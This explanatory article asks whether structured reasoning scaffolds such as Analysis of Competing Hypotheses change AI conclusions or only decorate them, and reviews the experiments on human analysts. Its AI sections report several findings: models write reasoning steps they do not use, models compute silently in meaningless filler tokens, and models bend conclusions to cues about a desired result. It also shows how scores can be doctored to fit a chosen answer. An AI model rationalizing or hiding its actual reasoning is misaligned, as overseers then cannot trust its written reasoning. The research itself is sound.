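# Do structured reasoning scaffolds change AI conclusions or only rationalize them?

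## What a reasoning scaffold is, and what makes one decorative

A reasoning scaffold is a set of steps, forms or separate model calls that someone imposes on an AI system's reasoning before the system reaches a conclusion. The system is built around a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. The base model is that program without the scaffold. If asked why a computer network failed, a base model might simply name a cause. A scaffold might make it list several possible causes and score each piece of evidence against every one of them before naming a cause.

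It is hard to tell from the finished page whether the scores led to the answer or the model would have given the same answer anyway. Intelligence agencies have the same difficulty with the written procedures they teach their analysts, and AI developers have borrowed several of those procedures.

Engineers use "scaffolding" more broadly. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it as additional software around an AI system that helps it perform a task, and its first example is access to a calculator. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) also includes memory systems and planning mechanisms. A calculator or a memory store imposes no steps between evidence and conclusion, so neither is a reasoning scaffold by itself.

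A scaffold also differs from a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Many current models write a chain of thought without a scaffold, in whatever form they learned in training. According to the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such intermediate steps can improve accuracy and can indicate how the model arrived at its answer. The second claim is contested, and the same doubt applies to scaffolds, since the model usually fills them in with the same kind of text.

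### Four kinds of scaffold

The simplest kind of scaffold is a prompt template, a written instruction added to the model's input along with the question. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models generate hypotheses, includes a set of these. One tells the model to build a table that compares each piece of evidence with each hypothesis and to mark each cell consistent, inconsistent or not applicable. Another tells it to put the evidence in strict chronological order. When a template has the model do the whole task in a single reply, nothing outside the model enforces the order of the steps.

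A sequence of separate model calls does enforce it. Each step is a new request, and the model sees only what the developer passes on from earlier steps. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a two-call design in which the model first writes a plan without access to tools, then carries it out in response to a new prompt containing the plan. Starace's three-role design has a planner that divides the task, an actor that carries out the parts, and a rater that reviews progress and can request revisions.

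In an agent loop with tools, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. It searches the web, runs code or opens a file, reads the result, and continues from there. The loop sets the order of these steps but leaves most of their content up to the model.

In the last kind, the model fills in a form and ordinary code calculates the conclusion from the entries. Real systems mix all four kinds.

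### The outage matrix

A structured analytic technique is a written procedure that agencies teach intelligence analysts to make their reasoning explicit and less biased. In *LLM SATs FTW*, a talk to cyber security specialists, Roberts (2025) proposed giving these techniques to language models, arguing that analysts should use them but often can't. One of the best known, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), comes from Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book of articles first written for internal use at the CIA.

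Heuer's complaint was that analysts tend to pick the answer that feels likeliest, look for evidence that supports it, find plenty, and stop. That is confirmation bias: favouring evidence, or readings of evidence, that support what one already believes. The trouble is that much of the supporting evidence would fit other answers as well. The book's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps against this:

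1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who think differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and things one would expect to see but does not.
3. Draw up a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, and work along each row, judging how well that item fits every hypothesis.
4. Reword the hypotheses where necessary and drop evidence that fails to separate them.
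5. Work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis.
6. Check how far the result hangs on a few items, and what would follow if those were wrong.
7. Report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be mistaken.

In an invented example of the scoring, a company's computers go down, and there are three hypotheses: an attack (H1), a faulty software update (H2) and a hardware fault (H3). Heuer left the notation to the analyst. A common numerical scale runs from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), with 0 for neutral or irrelevant.

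| Evidence | H1: attack | H2: faulty update | H3: hardware fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: the outage began minutes after an update | −1 | +2 | 0 |
| E2: logins from an unknown address | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| E3: only updated machines failed | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| E4: no data left the network | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum of the negative scores** | **−3** | **−1** | **−3** |

This table is an evidence matrix, and the rule that turns its scores into a conclusion is called the aggregation rule. In ACH, the analyst adds up only the negative scores and chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, so H2 wins with −1. Heuer ignored the positive scores because, he argued, anyone can list plenty of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis, whereas solid evidence against one is hard to find. Adding all the scores instead gives −1, +3 and −3, which keeps H2 first but breaks the tie between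 attack and hardware fault.

The items also differ in diagnosticity, meaning how well each separates one hypothesis from the others. E3 is the most diagnostic. Removing it changes the sums to −2, −1 and −1, so the faulty update ties with the hardware fault, while removing any other single row leaves H2 in front. A fifth item such as "staff could not log in" would fit all three hypotheses about equally well, so step 4 would delete it.

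Heuer called the count of minuses only a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than other evidence. Psychologists have since tested ACH on working analysts.

### Reliance and decorative structure

Reliance is the degree to which changing the content of a structure changes the conclusion. Suppose a language model has filled in the outage matrix and then concluded "faulty update". To test reliance, someone could swap the contents of the H1 and H2 columns, give the altered matrix back to the model and ask for the conclusion again. Under the ACH rule, the answer should now be "attack". If the model still writes "faulty update", and would do so whatever the cells contained, the matrix is decorative structure.

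If a single edit to the scaffold doesn't change the conclusion, that is only weak evidence that the scaffold is decorative, because some edits shouldn't change it. Cutting H2's score on E1 from +2 to +1 makes no difference under a rule that counts only negative scores, so a model that still picks H2 is applying the rule correctly. Deleting E1 shouldn't change the winner either, because E3 already counts against both rivals.

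Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, dealt with this problem for the individual steps of a chain of thought. They altered the numbers in one step by small random amounts and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They did so once with all the earlier steps intact, which tests whether the answer needs the step, and once with the earlier steps altered too, which tests whether the step can carry the answer without their support. The score for a step is the average size of the two shifts:

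score = ½ (|shift with earlier steps intact| + |shift with earlier steps altered|)

A step can score well by either route, so a step the model didn't need may still count as real. Steps scoring 0.005 or less, an average shift of at most half a percentage point of confidence, count as decorative. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, more than 30% of the steps written by the large open model Kimi-K2.6 scored below that cut-off. The cut-off is a choice, and the test alters numbers, which suits arithmetic better than judgments about evidence. Still, the result makes decoration a matter of degree, since the same piece of reasoning can contain both used and unused steps.

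### Four questions that people run together

When someone says that a scaffold "works", they may be answering any of these:

- Does the conclusion differ from the one the base model reaches unaided?
- Does the conclusion depend on the content of the structure?
- Is the conclusion more accurate?
- Can a reader check the conclusion better?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose a base model blames the update both before and after filling in the matrix. Comparing the two answers will show no effect. But if swapping the columns changes the answer to "attack", the conclusion relied on the scores, so the scaffold was not decorative even though the model's correct answer stayed the same. Relying on the scores does not guarantee accuracy either. If a copying error had swapped the columns, the same model would have blamed the wrong cause.

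In the opposite case, the answer changes even though the scaffold contains nothing a reader could agree or disagree with. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put meaningless filler between a question and the place for the answer, and had models answer without any written reasoning. With rows of dots or plain counting as filler, the open model DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on sums that need one remembered fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. On small systems of equations, it rose from 31% to 61%. The model was evidently using the extra positions to compute. When Brauer and colleagues copied its internal state at the dots from one sum into another, the model gave the first sum's answer about 13% of the time.

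Averages can also understate how many answers changed. On sums with two remembered facts, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler turned about 9% of its answers from wrong to right, so a fair number must have changed from right to wrong. These were short problems, and another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained nothing on the addition tasks. We don't know how much of this effect a long analytic scaffold would produce. But a scaffold always makes the model write or read more, so a changed answer alone can't show that the scores caused the change.

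A scaffold can also change a model's answers for a more mundane reason, such as leaving out part of the question. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both without a scaffold and inside three different ones. An agent loop and a multi-agent design each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points. The third scaffold, which splits a question among several worker calls and merges their replies, lowered it by 7.3 points. It had dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the workers' inputs, so those workers were answering open-ended questions. Its effect also varied widely between models. On the same items testing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

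A large difference in accuracy between scaffolds does not show whether the model relied on the plans inside them. In Starace's comparison, on the harder of two levels of a benchmark of general-assistant tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold, excluding runs hit by a software fault, and by 14 points when those runs counted as failures. The plain agent loop scored lowest in the 28-point comparison, but it also had different tools from the other two designs, which may explain part of the gap. Starace compared whole scaffolds without altering the plans inside them, so the figures cannot show whether the model would have done as well with a different plan.

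Heuer wanted the matrix to serve as an audit trail, so that people who disagreed could find the cell they disagreed about. The matrix can serve this purpose even when it doesn't change the conclusion. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a workbench in which an analyst compared two opposed five-year judgments about magnet supply and dependence on China against the same body of evidence. The system retrieved the evidence and marked how each piece bore on both judgments. Neither judgment had much support, and most of the evidence described conditions common to both. The example is a demonstration with no comparison group, but it is useful for an analyst to learn that the evidence doesn't separate two forecasts, whichever one the system rates higher.

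### Two places where rationalization can enter

Rationalization means producing reasons to fit a conclusion that those reasons did not help determine. In a scaffold like the outage matrix, this can happen when the model reaches its conclusion without relying on the cells, or earlier, when it fills in the cells to fit the conclusion rather than the evidence.

In the first case, the model may score the evidence honestly, as in the table, but it then writes the answer it would have written anyway. If that answer is "faulty update", nothing on the page looks wrong. ACH allows this by design, since Heuer insisted that the matrix "should not dictate the conclusion" and that the analyst must decide. That is sensible advice for a human expert with knowledge that fits in no cell. In an AI scaffold, the same freedom lets the model reach a conclusion that doesn't depend on the matrix, and changing the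 cells is the way to find out whether it has.

In the second case, the conclusion follows from the cells because the cells were adjusted to produce it. Suppose a model or a person is already inclined to blame an attack. They could argue that the timing in E1 proves little, since an intruder could have waited for an update as cover, and change H1's score there from −1 to 0. E3 also becomes 0, because the intruder may have come in through the update itself, and E4 becomes 0 if the aim was disruption rather than theft. Each change is defensible on its own, but together they raise H1 from −3 to 0, and attack now beats the faulty update. Under Heuer's instructions, an analyst who disagrees with the matrix must have left out an important factor and should go back and add it. Honest analysts will use this instruction to repair an incomplete matrix, but others can use it to keep adding factors until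 their preferred hypothesis wins.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested fourteen models on a simulated analysis of hospital mergers with a known right answer. Cues about the desired result shifted the models' conclusions even though the evidence stayed the same, and the models most likely to be right under neutral wording were often among the most easily swayed. The experiment didn't test matrix scores, but we can infer that the same cues would probably affect scores that a model fills in itself.

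Swapping columns will not expose doctored scores, because the conclusion does follow from them. A program that adds up the negatives would return "attack" from the doctored matrix every time. Catching the problem requires changing the evidence itself, for instance by telling the model that machines without the update failed too, and seeing whether the scores change.

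## Do structured techniques change what intelligence analysts conclude?

Two failures pushed US intelligence agencies towards structured analytic techniques. The agencies did not prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 invasion, partly because they believed an informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring analysts to use the techniques, as Coulthart's doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, recounts.

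There was little evidence at the time that the techniques worked. Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson argued instead that a technique has "face validity" if it is designed to counter a proven weakness in human thinking and appears to succeed, according to *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016). Heuer pointed out in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the mandate or the resources to test the techniques systematically. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014, no agency was routinely measuring how the techniques affected the quality of its work.

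Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, and one in three reported never using a structured technique. Analysts often told the RAND team that the techniques take too long, but Coulthart's survey found no significant relation between time pressure and use. Use was associated with training and with a belief that the techniques were valuable.

### The first experiments on ACH

Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, ran the first experiment on ACH, and the Joint Military Intelligence College published his results in 2000. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), he wanted to settle whether analysis is an art or a science. Agencies should rely on the intuition of the analysts with the best records if it is an art, and train everyone to choose and apply suitable methods if it is a science. Folker gave analysts at regional military intelligence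 centres two problems, and compared those who used structured hypothesis testing with those who worked less formally. The technique markedly improved accuracy on one problem and made little difference on the other. He took this as support for the scientific view, but with only two problems it is hard to know why the technique helped more on one than the other.

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the fault Heuer designed it to correct. Folker had not tested this. The researchers did the study for the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, and it appeared in a journal in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author. The 24 participants all worked for a large research company, and half had been intelligence analysts. They received 60 pieces of evidence about the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship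 USS Iowa. Nobody has conclusively established what caused the explosion. The participants weighed three explanations: a crewman rammed the powder bags in too hard, friction produced a spark, or the gun captain planted a device.

Twelve of them, chosen at random, took a tutorial on ACH and scored each item of evidence against all three causes as they read it. The other twelve read the evidence and filled in the matrix only after giving their final verdict. After every 15 items, everyone divided 100 points among the three causes to show how likely they thought each one was.

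The researchers had ordered the evidence so that first impressions would mislead. The first 30 items favoured the rammed powder and the planted device. Later items counted against both, and by the end friction had the least evidence against it, by the researchers' scoring. Both groups still ranked the rammed powder first at the end. The ACH users raised friction from an average of 23 points to 32, while the comparison group went from 30 to 29, but individual answers varied so widely that the difference between the groups could easily be chance. The participants also disagreed with the researchers about what some of the evidence showed, so still favouring the rammed powder was not necessarily a mistake.

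The results on bias were clearer. If people judge new evidence to suit what they already believe, then those who are surest of a cause after one round should score the next round's evidence more in its favour. Cheikes and colleagues measured this as a correlation, where 0 means no link between the earlier belief and the later scores:

| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.28 | 0.36 |
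| With analytic experience | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |
| Without analytic experience | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. ACH greatly reduced bias among people with no experience as analysts, but there is no sign that it helped those with experience.

Even the result for novices is fragile. It comes from comparing seven people with five, and the significance test pools nine correlations from the same few people as if they were separate observations. The comparison group also scored the evidence after reaching a verdict, so the verdict could have influenced the scores. The researchers found no sign of this, but they checked only the experienced analysts.

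The study is more informative about what confirmation bias looks like. People rarely read contrary evidence as support, reversing the researchers' reading in only 14 of 984 ratings. They agreed about which way an item pointed, but gave it more weight when it favoured the hypothesis they preferred. When the comparison group wrongly found meaning in an item that had no bearing on a hypothesis, they read it as support in 61 of 78 cases after the first round. The ACH users made at least as many such errors, but these were split almost evenly, with 53 of 101 read as support. ACH users therefore filled in the cells differently, but the difference had no clear connection with which cause they preferred, so it doesn't count as a reduction in confirmation bias.

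Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, warn that a sample of 24 is too small to trust either the positive or the negative findings. They also report a later experiment by Martha Whitesmith (2019), which used the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff. Her participants analysed a scenario adapted from pre-war intelligence on Iraqi weapons. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to weight information according to when it arrives.

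### Evidence of doubtful quality

Real intelligence comes from sources who may be mistaken or lying, and it is usually expressed in words such as "likely" rather than in percentages. Karvetski and Mandel built both features into an experiment in which 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, played analysts for a police agency. In six graffiti cases, the participants judged whether the suspect was a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check and claims from two informants, each of whom had a NATO reliability code.

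Before seeing the cases, everyone put numbers on the labels. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean a 75% chance, expects an informant of unknown reliability to be right 55% of the time and expects a top-rated one to be right 95% of the time. The background check says that the suspect is likely a street artist, the unknown informant agrees, and the top-rated informant says gang member. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then multiplies the odds:

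odds of street artist = (0.75 / 0.25) × (0.55 / 0.45) × (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 0.19

Odds of 0.19 mean a probability of about 16%, so this person's own estimates imply an 84% probability that the suspect is a gang member. Researchers can check whether people's conclusions fit their own view of the evidence, even though the case is invented and no one can say who really painted the wall.

About half the participants went straight to a judgment. The rest used the version of ACH in a popular software tool, which weights the scores by ratings of each item's reliability and relevance. In the researchers' illustration of the case above, "gang member" scores 2.5 points for inconsistency and "street artist" scores 4. ACH favors the hypothesis with the lower score, so it gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem, but it has no rule for turning the scores into probabilities.

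The two groups performed about equally. Participants' probabilities favoured the same hypothesis as Bayes' theorem in roughly 65% of cases, with no significant difference between the groups. Their probabilities were much too close to 50%, and those for the two possibilities added up to well over 100%, although a suspect had to be one or the other. In 74% of cases, participants recommended the possibility they had just rated more probable, again with no significant difference between the groups.

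One comparison came out slightly against ACH. The six cases formed three pairs with the labels swapped, so the answers within each pair should have mirrored each other. They were off by an average of 18 percentage points in the comparison group and 22 among ACH users. The difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance, but it doesn't support the common belief that a set procedure makes judgments more repeatable. Karvetski and Mandel suspect that the extra steps add noise. Heuer never defined "consistent", for example. One person may take it to mean that the evidence would be probable if the hypothesis were true, and another that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, which can be a very different number.

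The matrices also showed that participants gave weight to evidence they had themselves rated as no better than a coin toss. Such evidence shouldn't favour either hypothesis, but it counted about 30% as much as perfectly reliable evidence towards whichever hypothesis the informant named. At that rate, three such informants can roughly cancel out one perfectly reliable one. The comparison group never filled in a matrix, so we can't tell whether ACH caused this error or only made it visible.

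In related work that Karvetski and Mandel summarise, they and Daniel Irwin tested more directly how ACH changes a person's conclusions by having people judge the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using it. The judgments became less coherent after ACH, and they were not significantly more accurate than those of a comparison group. When the researchers averaged several people's judgments, the averages from before ACH were more accurate than those from after, and the gap widened as they averaged more people.

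Participants in that experiment also tended to count the same information twice, scoring two items that always went together as if they were independent. In the outage example, this would be like entering two alerts from a single sensor as separate evidence of an attack. Pointing out the overlap made the error worse. An evidence matrix has a row for each item but nowhere to record that two rows depend on each other, so someone who fills it in diligently can easily become overconfident.

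### People with little bias to correct

A debiasing technique can only help people who are biased. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. Some learned about ACH, and the others received general information about biases. Each student could then ask 6 questions from a list of 24. Half the listed questions would bring out incriminating information and the other half exonerating information.

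The researchers expected students without ACH to look for proof of guilt, but both groups preferred the exonerating questions and rated the exonerating answers as more important to their decision. The two groups also rated the suspect about equally likely to be guilty. The comparison group showed so little bias towards guilt that ACH had almost none to remove. The students who had learned ACH also didn't apply it properly, and only around a third of them reported using the matrix. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to get people to use ACH than about its effects when they do.

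Working analysts may also need less correction than Heuer assumed. Sixty-two Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, none of them following ACH instructions, solved puzzles that each presented two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence in a completed matrix. Psychologists had arranged the entries so that the answers would show which evidence people used. About 66% weighed evidence for and against, and 19% relied only on supporting evidence, the habit that worried Heuer. Another 15% relied only on evidence against, as ACH prescribes.

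Two of the puzzles differed in how credible the evidence on each side was, so anyone who took credibility into account should have chosen one hypothesis in the first and the other in the second. About 83% switched. This is close to a test of reliance, but an easy one, because the puzzles were invented and the participants had no earlier opinion to defend. Of those who weighed evidence for and against, 98% switched, compared with a third of the nine or so who counted only evidence against. That group is far too small to settle the matter, but the result doesn't favor the ACH rule of ignoring supporting evidence.

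The same psychologists had already shown that the layout of the table matters. They gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same material in one of three formats: an ACH-style matrix with the hypotheses across the top, the same matrix turned on its side, or a paragraph of text for each hypothesis. In one puzzle, counting only the supporting evidence led to one answer, and considering the evidence against led to the other. Most people with the ACH layout or the text chose the support-only answer, while most with the sideways matrix avoided it.

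The psychologists suggest that reading along a row makes it easier to take in everything about one hypothesis before moving to the next. Nobody has tried this with more hypotheses, and most participants were young women without analytic training. Still, changing the format changed which hypothesis people chose, even though the evidence was the same, and Heuer's own format did no better than ordinary prose.

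### Devil's advocates and scenarios

Researchers have tested ACH in experiments more than most structured techniques, but agencies use many others, including devil's advocacy, in which a manager assigns someone to argue against the prevailing view. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared this role with authentic dissent in 2001. Artner and colleagues cite their paper among the evidence that an appointed advocate does not necessarily get people to re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes makes them more confident in the view they already held. This may be because people feel they have dealt with the objections once they have heard them.

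Coulthart, who reviewed research on 12 techniques, reached a more favourable verdict. He found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy and, more generally, that conflict tends to improve the quality of analysis. The two verdicts are compatible if the benefit comes mainly from real disagreement, which an agency can't produce just by assigning someone to play devil's advocate.

In scenario exercises, analysts work out several ways events could unfold. In two experiments that Philip Tetlock described in a 2005 book on expert political judgment, developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policymakers a number of futures they may have to deal with, not to predict anything. This reply is partly fair, but some analysts do attach probabilities to their scenarios, and readers may well think an outcome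 more probable after reading a vivid scenario about it, even if the writer didn't intend that.

### What 63 intelligence publications show

Artner and colleagues examined 63 documents published by US intelligence agencies: 29 CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014, 14 products of the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies, and 20 papers by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency from 2013. Eighteen showed signs of a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios.

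The 18 papers that used structured techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes. The papers without them tended to describe a consensus view and assume that present trends would continue, often without stating the assumptions behind that view. One structured paper identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment, weighed the evidence for and against each, and examined what would follow if the judgment were wrong. The reviewers also thought the structured papers were generally better at separating assumptions from judgments and at showing their logic. Many of the unstructured papers were excellent in other respects.

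The techniques' contribution is harder to determine. A paper built around three scenarios almost necessarily discusses more than one outcome. Analysts may also choose scenarios when they already think the future is highly uncertain. The reviewers knew which papers had used a technique when they judged them, and they acknowledged that in some cases analysts might have reached the same conclusions without one.

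A few of the papers may have used structured techniques only as decoration. One had a short box of alternative scenarios that did not directly contradict its main judgment, even though confidence in that judgment was only low to moderate. Another mentioned a brainstorming session between agencies, but the reviewers couldn't work out what it had added. Most of the scenario papers did not explain where their scenarios came from.

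The review did not examine accuracy, and the authors describe it as a pilot whose findings cannot be generalized to all intelligence products. It also has little bearing on ACH. The reviewers did not identify ACH in any of the 18 papers, though analysts may have used it earlier in their work without mentioning it. All 18 papers dealt mainly with how events might develop, whereas the battleship and graffiti experiments concerned past events.

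### The defence of the techniques

Coulthart's review is the most favourable reading of the research. From a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, he found moderate to strong evidence for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. But the larger experiments on ACH, published from 2018 onwards, after his review, have mostly not supported it. His own findings also cast doubt on looking for evidence against each hypothesis, the part of ACH that distinguishes it from ordinary careful thinking. Weighting the evidence appeared to matter more, and a small experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence suggested the same. So a matrix could be useful even if counting only the negative scores is not.

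Other defenders say that the techniques should not be judged by accuracy. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, says their main value lies in the quality, transparency and defensibility of reasoning. Colleagues can review a written structure and correct it as events develop, and analysts can learn from that feedback. Many practitioners also value the insights they get from working through a problem in an unfamiliar way. Artner and colleagues compare this kind of intelligence to the work of football scouts, whose job is to help a coach beat the other team, not to predict the score.

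Few of the experiments tested whether a written record helps readers find and challenge weak steps, so they give little reason to doubt that benefit. They give more reason to doubt that structured techniques improve the quality of reasoning. Karvetski and Mandel measured several aspects of that quality, including whether people's judgments were consistent with one another, and ACH improved none of them. Gustafson also argues that the discipline of structured work lowers the risk of a catastrophic misjudgment even where it improves accuracy only modestly. That may be true, but it is a claim about accuracy in rare and important cases, and nobody has tested it.

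Defenders of structured techniques also argue that laboratory experiments are too unlike the work of an intelligence agency. In most experiments, one person works alone on an invented problem, whereas agencies intend many techniques for groups, in which colleagues with different knowledge compare and argue over their scores. Critics have answered part of this objection. Karvetski and Mandel used vague and unreliable evidence because earlier experiments had supplied exact figures. They also point to the experiment with fifty UK analysts, in which professionals using ACH did no better than colleagues using their own methods.

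The point about groups still holds, since none of the experiments on ACH described here had a team work through a matrix together. But teams may not help much. Coulthart found that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity. In an older study, which Cheikes and colleagues set out to replicate, Army intelligence analysts worked in pairs on a battlefield problem. Whatever the pairs first believed, they grew more confident as evidence came in and gave less weight to reports that contradicted them. They were not using ACH, but working with a partner evidently did not remove the bias.

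Defenders can also argue that many participants never really used the technique. The law students mostly ignored the matrix, and a short tutorial can't replace years of practice. But agencies, too, have to train ordinary analysts in limited time. The philosopher Tim van Gelder objected in 2008 that ACH is cumbersome and requires too many judgments. The battleship exercise, with 60 items and three hypotheses, required 180. If people skip steps because there are too many, better training will have a limited effect, and a looser technique may serve them better. In one online experiment, people with a flexible set of aids produced better reasoning than either people who followed a fixed sequence of steps or people who had no aid.

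### Which outcomes moved

The most consistent sign of improvement is in the range of alternatives analysts present. However, the evidence comes from RAND's small sample, and the result partly reflects the fact that scenario papers present several alternatives by design.

In the battleship experiment, ACH reduced the influence of earlier beliefs on novices and evened out people's mistakes about irrelevant evidence, but it did not help experienced analysts. Whitesmith found no significant reduction in bias.

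Structured techniques have the weakest record on accuracy. Accuracy rose on one of Folker's two problems but fell in Tetlock's scenario experiments. Dhami et al. (2019), who ran the experiment with the fifty analysts, observed that ACH may increase error.

People who used ACH blamed the same cause for the explosion on the USS Iowa as people who did not, and law students who had learned ACH judged the suspect's guilt about as likely as other students did. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns produced the clearest change in which hypothesis people chose.

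## What fifty analysts did with the matrix they filled in

Researchers tested ACH on fifty UK intelligence analysts, kept their worksheets as well as their answers, and published two papers on them. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) examines the probabilities and ratings the analysts gave at the end. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) uses the worksheets to code what each analyst did at every step. Together, the papers show roughly where the matrix stopped influencing the answer.

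All fifty analysts were taking a training course at one intelligence organisation. On average, they were 28 years old and had worked as analysts for 14 months. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of them to take a half-day class in ACH before the experiment, and the other 25 took it afterwards.

The analysts read about an invented region with four tribes. The Acanda make up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. These shares are the base rates, the probabilities before anyone looks at the evidence. A government has captured a random inhabitant, given him a truth serum and asked him about 12 traits, such as his age, languages and religion. A table showed how common each trait was in each tribe, and the analysts had to judge which tribe the man came from.

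The ACH group worked through the eight steps on a response sheet. The control group got blank paper and a request to consider all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they rejected the alternatives.

### How Bayes' theorem solves the task

For each tribe, Bayes' theorem multiplies the base rate by the probability that a member would give the captive's 12 answers. The captive is under 40, like 90% of the Conda and Dengo but only 10% of the Acanda and Bango. He uses social media, like 75% of the Acanda and 25% of the Conda. Where he lacks a trait, the relevant figure is the share of the tribe that lacks it too: 90% of the Acanda practise a religion and he doesn't, so the figure for the Acanda is 10%. Multiplying all 12 figures gives the second row of this table:

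| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| Tribe members per million who match him on all 12 traits | 9.27 | 4.12 | 8.54 | 3.80 |
| Base rate × matching members | 0.46 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 1.71 |
| Probability that he belongs to the tribe | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |

The last row divides each product by the sum of all four. The captive is most likely a Conda, but the probability is slightly below 50%. The Conda lead only because of the base rates. His traits fit the Acanda a little better, and if the tribes were equal in size, the Acanda would lead by 36% to 33%.

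The calculation assumes that the traits are independent within each tribe. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not require this, but they found no sign that any analyst had assumed otherwise.

### Why an ACH tally can give a different answer

An evidence matrix has no place for base rates unless the analyst enters them as a row of evidence. It also replaces exact percentages with a few marks. Suppose an analyst enters −2 where only 10% of a tribe would give the captive's answer, −1 where 25% would, and no negative mark where 40% or more would. Each of the four tribes then scores −7, or −5 if every negative mark counts as −1. An analyst who followed the ACH rule with these cut-offs couldn't tell the most likely tribe from the least likely one.

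Other cut-offs break the tie, but the resulting ranking can be wrong. If 40% also earns a −1, the Dengo drop to −9 and come last on their own, although they are the second most likely.

Mandel and colleagues also object to the rule of ignoring supporting evidence. In their example, one hypothesis has scores of +2, +2, +2, +2 and −2, and another has 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. ACH prefers the second, even though it has almost nothing in its favour. They suspect that the rule comes from misapplying the philosopher Karl Popper's work on falsification. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, but intelligence analysts mostly deal with claims about particular events, which one piece of contrary evidence can seldom disprove.

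The choice between −1 and −2 can also decide the result. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against hypothesis A and three count more strongly against B. They all score each item against A as −1, for a total of −5. The first is quick to use −2 and gives B a total of −6, the second gives it −5, and the third, who reserves −2 for extreme cases, gives it −3. The first analyst prefers A, the second has a tie and the third prefers B, even though they read the evidence the same way.

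### From the matrix to the conclusion

The worksheets show that ACH changed much of the analysts' process. Some totals below are less than 25 because the researchers couldn't code every worksheet.

| What the analyst did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of diagnosticity | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was to key items or assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
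| Used base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Counted only the evidence against each tribe | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the Conda as most likely | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH users did better on the first three rows, which concern handling the evidence. They did worse on base rates, probably because none of the eight steps mentions them. But the control group's better use of base rates gave it no visible advantage in choosing the right tribe, the Conda. About a third of each group chose it, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing.

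The results may have been similar partly because many of the controls invented something close to ACH. Sixteen of them drew a matrix, 14 with the tribes across the top as Heuer recommends, and 20 scored the evidence in some way. Eight of these 20 added up the percentages for each tribe or did something similar, which is wrong because probabilities of independent traits have to be multiplied. Even without arithmetic errors, adding gives the Acanda and the Conda 570 points each, so the least likely tribe ties with the most likely. The experiment therefore compared ACH with improvised methods that were often structured too.

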